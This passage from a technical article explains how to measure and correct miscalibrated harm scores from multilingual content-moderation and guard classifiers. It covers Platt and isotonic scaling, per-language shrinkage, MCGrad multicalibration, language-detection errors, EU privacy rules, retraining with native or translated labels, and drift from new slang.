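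Disagreement was highest in Japanese and low in Kiswahili, so the amount of text available in a language doesn't fully explain it. Some of it may come from differences between annotators. Each institute labelled the languages it knew, usually with few annotators, and the Japanese team may have been stricter than the Kenyan one. Annotators also sometimes changed their answers when they saw the same prompt again. The right answer could also depend on the country. One Cantonese prompt was supposed to test copyright violations with T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the annotators were applying Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired.

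A model judge's mistakes matter even more when harm is rare. Dobi and colleagues use a language model to label Pinterest's samples, and they calculate that if 0.1% of content is harmful and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its positive labels are false. If *r* is the share of harmful items the judge catches and *f* is its false positive rate, the true harm rate θ follows from the measured rate *m*:

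$$\theta = \frac{m-f}{r-f}$$

With *r* at 90% and *f* at 0.1%, a measured rate of 0.19% means a true rate of 0.10%. But *r* and *f* can differ by language. If *f* is 0.05% in English and 0.2% in Tamil, and all else is equal, the judge will report about twice as much harm in Tamil. To correct for this, people have to check the judge in each language. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, they would have to read about 10,000 harmless messages to find ten mistakes.

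## Correcting the scores: recalibration, retraining and translation

Once an audit finds that scores are wrong for some language or group, the operator has to correct them. The methods that take the least work leave the classifier unchanged and adjust its scores afterwards. They differ mainly in how many labelled messages they need.

### One curve for everyone

Temperature scaling fits only one number, so it needs the fewest labels. It can't move a score across 0.5, because dividing a logit by a positive number never changes its sign. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a multiplier and a shift, so it can also raise or lower all the scores together. Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls as the raw score rises. It needs more labels because it estimates a harm rate for each range of scores.

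All three methods give the same corrected score to any two messages with the same raw score. In the two-group example, 18% of group A's messages at 0.2 are harmful, compared with 40% of group B's. A's scores should go down and B's should go up, but a single curve must map both to the same value. The best value is the harm rate for the two groups together, which is 0.2, so all three leave the scores unchanged.

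A single curve can still work if the groups' scores don't overlap. In the guard-model example, the logits in language X were 2 too low, so messages with an 80% chance of harm scored 0.35 in X and 0.80 in English. Isotonic regression on both languages would raise 0.35 to 0.80 and leave the English scores alone. This works only because no English message in the example scores 0.35. Real scores spread over the whole range, so the curve would also raise English scores of 0.35.

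### A curve for each language

An operator can instead fit Platt scaling separately in each language, or fit only the shift, which takes fewer labels. When a language has few labels, chance can badly distort its curve. Shrinkage reduces this problem by pulling each language's estimate towards the estimate for all languages together. If *d* is the shift estimated from a language's own labels and *d*<sub>0</sub> is the pooled shift, the system applies

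$$w\,d + (1-w)\,d_0, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + v}, \qquad v = \frac{1}{\sum_k s_k(1-s_k)}$$

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true shifts across languages, and *v* is roughly the variance of *d* due to chance. The sum runs over the language's labelled messages, and *s* is each message's corrected score. A message with a score of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the sum, while one with a score of 0.02 adds only 0.02, so labels for uncertain messages are the most informative.

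Suppose the pooled shift is zero, τ is 1, and the shift estimated from the labels in X is 2, which is correct. The last column gives the corrected score of messages that should score 0.80.

| Labels in X | Typical chance error in the shift | Weight on X's own labels | Shift applied | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.97 | 52% | 1.03 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 78% | 1.56 | 0.72 |
| 300 | 0.31 | 91% | 1.83 | 0.77 |
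| 1,000 | 0.17 | 97% | 1.95 | 0.79 |

Without shrinkage, a score based on 30 labels could easily be 0.60 or 0.91 instead of 0.80. Shrinkage makes the estimate steadier, but it relies on X resembling the other languages. It lowers the average error across languages, but an unusual language with few labels stays under-corrected.

Groups can also overlap, as when a message in Bengali mentions a religion. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) describes a logistic regression that fits a shift for every group at once, so this message would get two shifts. The method achieves multiaccuracy, which isn't enough to repair a group like B. A separate Platt curve for B would repair it exactly, because B has only two scores and the curve has two adjustable numbers.

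### MCGrad step by step

Errors may also depend on combinations of features, as with short Bengali replies that score above 0.6. Multicalibration can correct these errors, but the original algorithm requires a list of groups, and Tax and colleagues found that many engineers at Meta struggled to write one. Their method, MCGrad, requires only a list of features, such as language, country and message length. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

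1. Set aside some of the labelled messages for validation, and convert the classifier's scores to logits.
2. Train boosted trees to correct the logits, using the features and the current score as inputs. Because the score is an input, a tree can pick out Bengali messages that score between 0.6 and 0.9.
3. Add the trees' output to the logits, then multiply the result by one fitted number, which is usually close to 1.
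4. Measure log loss on the validation messages. Log loss is a penalty that grows as the score gives the true label less probability. If it has fallen, return to step 2 with the new scores as an input.
5. When log loss stops falling, discard the last round and refit the earlier rounds on all the labelled messages.

MCGrad keeps the original scores if its first round doesn't improve them. On four of the larger test datasets, it ran for 20 to 35 rounds. The multicalibration error more than doubled on six of the 11 datasets when it stopped after one round.

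MCGrad's default settings prevent it from fitting noise, but they also limit how well it can correct scores in languages with few labels. Each leaf of a tree must contain at least 160 labelled messages, and their values of *s*(1 − *s*) must add up to at least 20. At scores near 0.01, meeting the second requirement takes about 2,000 messages. A language with only 100 labelled messages therefore can't get its own correction and has to share one with other languages.

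The 11 datasets cover subjects such as income, credit and medical visits. Tax and colleagues started from a logistic regression and measured how much each method reduced multicalibration error, which is the strongest evidence of miscalibration in any group. They used two collections of groups, a large one generated by software and a short list of named groups.

| Method | Average reduction, generated groups | Average reduction, named groups |
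|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
| Jin and colleagues' method | 12% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |
| Original multicalibration algorithm | 1% | 36% |

As expected, Jin and colleagues' method and the original algorithm did little for the unnamed groups, because they received only the named ones. On the named groups, MCGrad was only slightly better than Jin and colleagues' method, so an operator who already knows which languages and identities to protect may gain little from MCGrad's ability to find groups by itself. Its speed could still be a reason to use it. With 1,000 groups, MCGrad took about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with about 5,000 for the original algorithm.

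Tax and colleagues also tested MCGrad on 27 live models at Meta that already used Platt scaling. In A/B tests, which compare two versions on live traffic, the MCGrad version was significantly better for 24 of them. On another 120 models, MCGrad improved ECE for 86%, but for the worst-affected tenth, ECE rose by about 8% or more. Tax and colleagues examined some of the models that got worse and mostly blamed mistakes in how engineers had set up the data. For the live models, they report overall accuracy and calibration, not calibration within groups.

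The public datasets were all tabular, with each case a row of facts such as age and occupation. Tax and colleagues note that MCGrad could also use text, through embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), but they had not explored this. A moderation system could run MCGrad on the classifier's score and facts such as language and country, without using the text, but the paper reports no test of this on a safety classifier.

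### Whether multicalibration is needed

Many models may not need multicalibration. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two image and two language datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. For simple neural networks on tabular data, multicalibration did not improve calibration in the worst-calibrated group. Platt scaling and isotonic regression sometimes did nearly as well as multicalibration, with much less computation and no settings to tune.

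The results were more favourable to multicalibration on the two language datasets, Civil Comments and a set of Amazon reviews. Hansen and colleagues found that the algorithms tended to work best when data was plentiful, as it was for images and language, and that they could help large language models. But the largest model they tested had only 90 million parameters, far fewer than most current guard models.

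Theory also gives a reason to expect good models to need less correction. If a simple rule could improve a network's scores for some group, a slightly larger network could include that rule and reach a lower loss. A network that is already close to the lowest possible loss therefore leaves few such improvements. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) turns this idea into a theorem. As Hansen and colleagues point out, the proof assumes idealised training, so it can't guarantee that a particular guard model is multicalibrated.

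Tax and colleagues write that their results contradict the finding that isotonic regression is often competitive. The difference may be partly due to their starting model, a logistic regression, which can't learn that a feature matters only in combination with another unless someone adds the combination. It therefore leaves more errors to correct than a neural network does. But the 27 live models were boosted trees, which can learn combinations, and most of them still improved.

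For toxicity classifiers, the best evidence comes from Jin and colleagues, whose method trains trees of depth two on the score and group memberships. Unlike the original algorithm, it doesn't divide the scores into intervals. The table compares the smoothed ECE in the worst group under this method and other corrections, using the Civil Comments test described earlier. A range means the result depended on the number of intervals.

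| Correction | Worst group's error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.119 |
| Multiaccuracy | 0.071 |
| Multicalibration, correcting the worst cell first | 0.065–0.091 |
| LSBoost, another multicalibration method | 0.037–0.046 |
| Jin and colleagues' method | 0.025 |

Multiaccuracy achieved about half of the best method's improvement, and correcting one cell at a time did no better in most settings. But Jin and colleagues did not test Platt scaling or isotonic regression, so we can't tell how much fitting a single curve would have helped.

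Detommaso and colleagues compared multicalibration with a single correction curve on a different task, estimating the probability that a language model had answered a question correctly. They formed groups by clustering similar questions or by asking the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether a question involved mathematics. They measured the squared calibration error within each of 16 subjects, such as law and medicine. The average error was 0.091 before correction, 0.027 with a single curve similar to Platt scaling, and 0.023 with their best multicalibration method.

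A method close to the original multicalibration algorithm reached only 0.041, which was worse than the single curve. The better version corrects wider ranges of scores, fits a small curve in each cell instead of adding a constant, and stops when error on held-out data no longer falls. An operator should therefore fit a single curve first and add group corrections only if they improve calibration on held-out messages from those groups.

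### What the system must know about each message

A correction for Bengali works only if the system recognises Bengali. Detommaso and colleagues allow groups based on almost any information, including facts about the user, as long as the system can tell which groups a message belongs to when it arrives. Asking a language model to identify each message's groups is flexible, but it adds cost and delay. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) looks for groups that the classifier has implicitly learned to distinguish, which may include some that nobody thought to list.

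Short, mixed or romanised messages can lead the system to apply the wrong language's correction. If it mistakes a message in language X for English, it leaves a raw score of 0.35 unchanged and lets the message through, although the message has an 80% chance of being harmful. If it mistakes an English message for X, it adds 2 to the logit, so a message with a 30% chance of being harmful scores 0.76 and the system blocks it.

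The system can reduce these errors by weighting each language's corrected score by the probability the language detector gives that language. If the detector gives a 60% chance of X and a 40% chance of English, corrected scores of 0.80 for X and 0.35 for English combine to 0.62. This method relies on accurate probabilities from the detector, which may not be accurate for romanised text. Another option is to treat messages with no clear language as a separate group with its own curve.

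Dialect and race are harder to handle. Software can estimate dialect from wording, as in the 2019 studies of African American English. But a live system that did this would in effect guess users' race to decide what they may post. It would often guess wrong, and if it also used information about the author, it would treat identical messages differently. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, organisations can't process data that reveals racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. An estimate of dialect used as a proxy for race could well fall under this rule.

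The operator can instead use group information only for fitting and auditing. The live system then uses text features, such as particular words or spellings, to correct the scores. Suppose a spelling appears in 80% of group B's messages and 2% of group A's, and is unrelated to harm within each group. Among messages that score 0.2, a correction based on the spelling raises the score to 0.36 for those that contain it and lowers it to 0.18 for the rest. B's average rises to 0.32, so the error in B shrinks from 20 points to about 8.

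The remaining error comes from not knowing the group. A's messages with the spelling also get a score of 0.36, twice their true harm rate. The spelling is still a proxy for the group, so this approach addresses privacy better than it addresses the objection to unequal treatment. The operator also needs some messages with known group membership to detect the remaining 8-point error.

EU law allows sensitive data to be used for this purpose only in limited cases. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk AI systems process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must restrict access to the data, must not pass it to others, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. Ordinary comment filters and chatbot guards aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses,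 so their operators can't assume this permission covers them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending it to other AI systems, so operators need to check which wording is in force. Using a panel of volunteers who explicitly consent to share their dialect or identity avoids much of the difficulty, though volunteers may not write like typical users.

### New labels, retraining and translation

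None of these corrections can restore lost ranking quality. In a case like language Y, the operator has to retrain the classifier, replace it, or translate messages into a language it handles better.

Labels from native speakers are expensive, but volunteers can supply many of them. To train a Polish guard, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (*Bielik Guard*, 2026) recruited more than 1,500 volunteers, who gave over 60,000 ratings of 6,885 texts. They trained it on the share of volunteers who put a text in each category of harm, so it could also learn where the volunteers disagreed. They then compared several guards on 3,000 random prompts that Polish users had sent to chatbots. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

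| Guard | Parameters | Prompts flagged | Correctly | Wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard | 124 million | 85 | 66 | 19 |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 124 million | 206 | 65 | 141 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 323 | 44 | 279 |
| Qwen3Guard | 600 million | 581 | 66 | 515 |

HerBERT-PL-Guard is the same size as Bielik Guard, but its developers trained it partly on translated data. It made about as many correct flags as Bielik Guard and seven times as many wrong ones. Bielik Guard's native training data may be one reason for the difference. Another may be that Bielik Guard covers five categories of harm, compared with 14 for HerBERT-PL-Guard, and annotators judged each guard by its own definition of harm. Wróbel and colleagues labelled only prompts that at least one guard had flagged, so their comparison doesn't measure how much harm each guard missed.

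Some of Bielik Guard's precision also came from a higher threshold for flagging crime. An earlier version wrongly flagged about twice as many of the 3,000 prompts. But on a separate set of prompts, nearly all about crime, the change lowered the share of harmful content it caught from 70% to 56%. An operator could make the same tradeoff with any guard whose scores are not all at or near zero or one.

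Translating the training data is cheaper. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, translated 30,000 English examples into 12 other languages and trained a guard meant to cover 100. The method relies on training in one language improving results in similar ones. In Assamese, a model trained only on Hindi had an F1 of 83.9%, compared with 84.7% for one trained on Assamese. In Sindhi, the Hindi model had an F1 of 86.1%, compared with 85.6% for one trained on Sindhi. A company that has already translated its training data into one language may therefore gain little from also translating it into smaller, related ones.

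These tests also used machine translations, which probably makes the guard look better than it is. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of natively collected texts, the larger version of CREST had an F1 of only 57%. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that this weaker result shows the limits of translated data.

Retraining on data that native speakers have checked can produce large gains. Azime and colleagues trained a general-purpose model, Tiny Aya Earth, on prompts paired with suitable answers or refusals. Its weighted F1 in ten African languages rose from 75.5% to 86.8%. A second model given the same kind of training improved mainly on English prompts and got worse at naming the type of harm. The test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts, so the gains could be smaller on real messages.

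Retraining also changes the scores, so the operator has to recalibrate afterwards. This is especially important after training for fairness, because both fairness methods that Surana tested made calibration worse overall. Training, recalibration and testing each need a separate set of labelled examples, which is a serious constraint in a language with only a few hundred labelled examples in total.

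An operator can translate each incoming message instead of retraining the classifier. On IndicSafe, a set of texts in Indian languages, the larger version of CREST had an F1 of 81.8% on the original texts and 84.9% on English translations. PolyGuard, which doesn't support most of these languages, had an F1 of 91.4% on the translations. Translation may therefore help mainly by letting an operator use a stronger guard. In the study of 51 languages, translation also nearly closed the gap in automatic decisions at a shared threshold.

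Translation adds expense and delay to every message, and it can remove the slang or wordplay that makes a message harmful. Romanised and mixed text may be hard for both the translator and the classifier. Translated sentences also differ from those English speakers write, so the operator needs to check calibration on translations from each language. Translation is a useful temporary measure because an operator can start using it before collecting any training labels in the language. Native labels take longer to gather but can improve both the classifier and the tests.

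### New slang and changing users

Any correction becomes outdated as users and language change. Tax and colleagues warn that MCGrad can make scores worse when the relation between messages and labels changes. Its validation messages come from the same data as its training messages, so validation can't detect a later change. Detommaso and colleagues note that their guarantees don't cover prompts written to defeat the system, which a guard model is likely to receive.

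A change in the base rate is the easiest to correct. In the earlier example, where the base rate rose from 2% to 10%, Elkan's formula raises every logit by about 1.7. The operator has to estimate only one number, the new base rate, and a modest sample of new labels is enough to do so.

New slang is harder to detect and correct. Suppose a classifier's scores for messages in some language are calibrated and average 0.05. A new coded insult then appears in 2% of messages, all of them harmful, and the classifier scores these at 0.05 too. The harm rate rises by 1.9 points. If people label 200 random messages a week, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about 1.5 points, so it would take nearly three weeks of labels to see the change clearly.

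A native speaker could notice the new insult in the first week, because it would appear in about four of the 200 messages. Reviewers therefore need a way to report new terms. The operator then has to add the term as a feature or retrain the classifier with new examples. Refitting the language's calibration curve wouldn't solve the problem, because it would slightly raise the score of every message now at 0.05, and most of those are harmless.

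Frequent refitting makes each new curve less reliable, because it is fitted to fewer labels. Shrinkage can help too, by pulling this month's curve towards last month's instead of towards those of other languages. It should be weaker after a sudden event, when last month's curve is a poor guide. Wróbel and colleagues keep their public labelling page open so that they can recalibrate Bielik Guard as social norms change.
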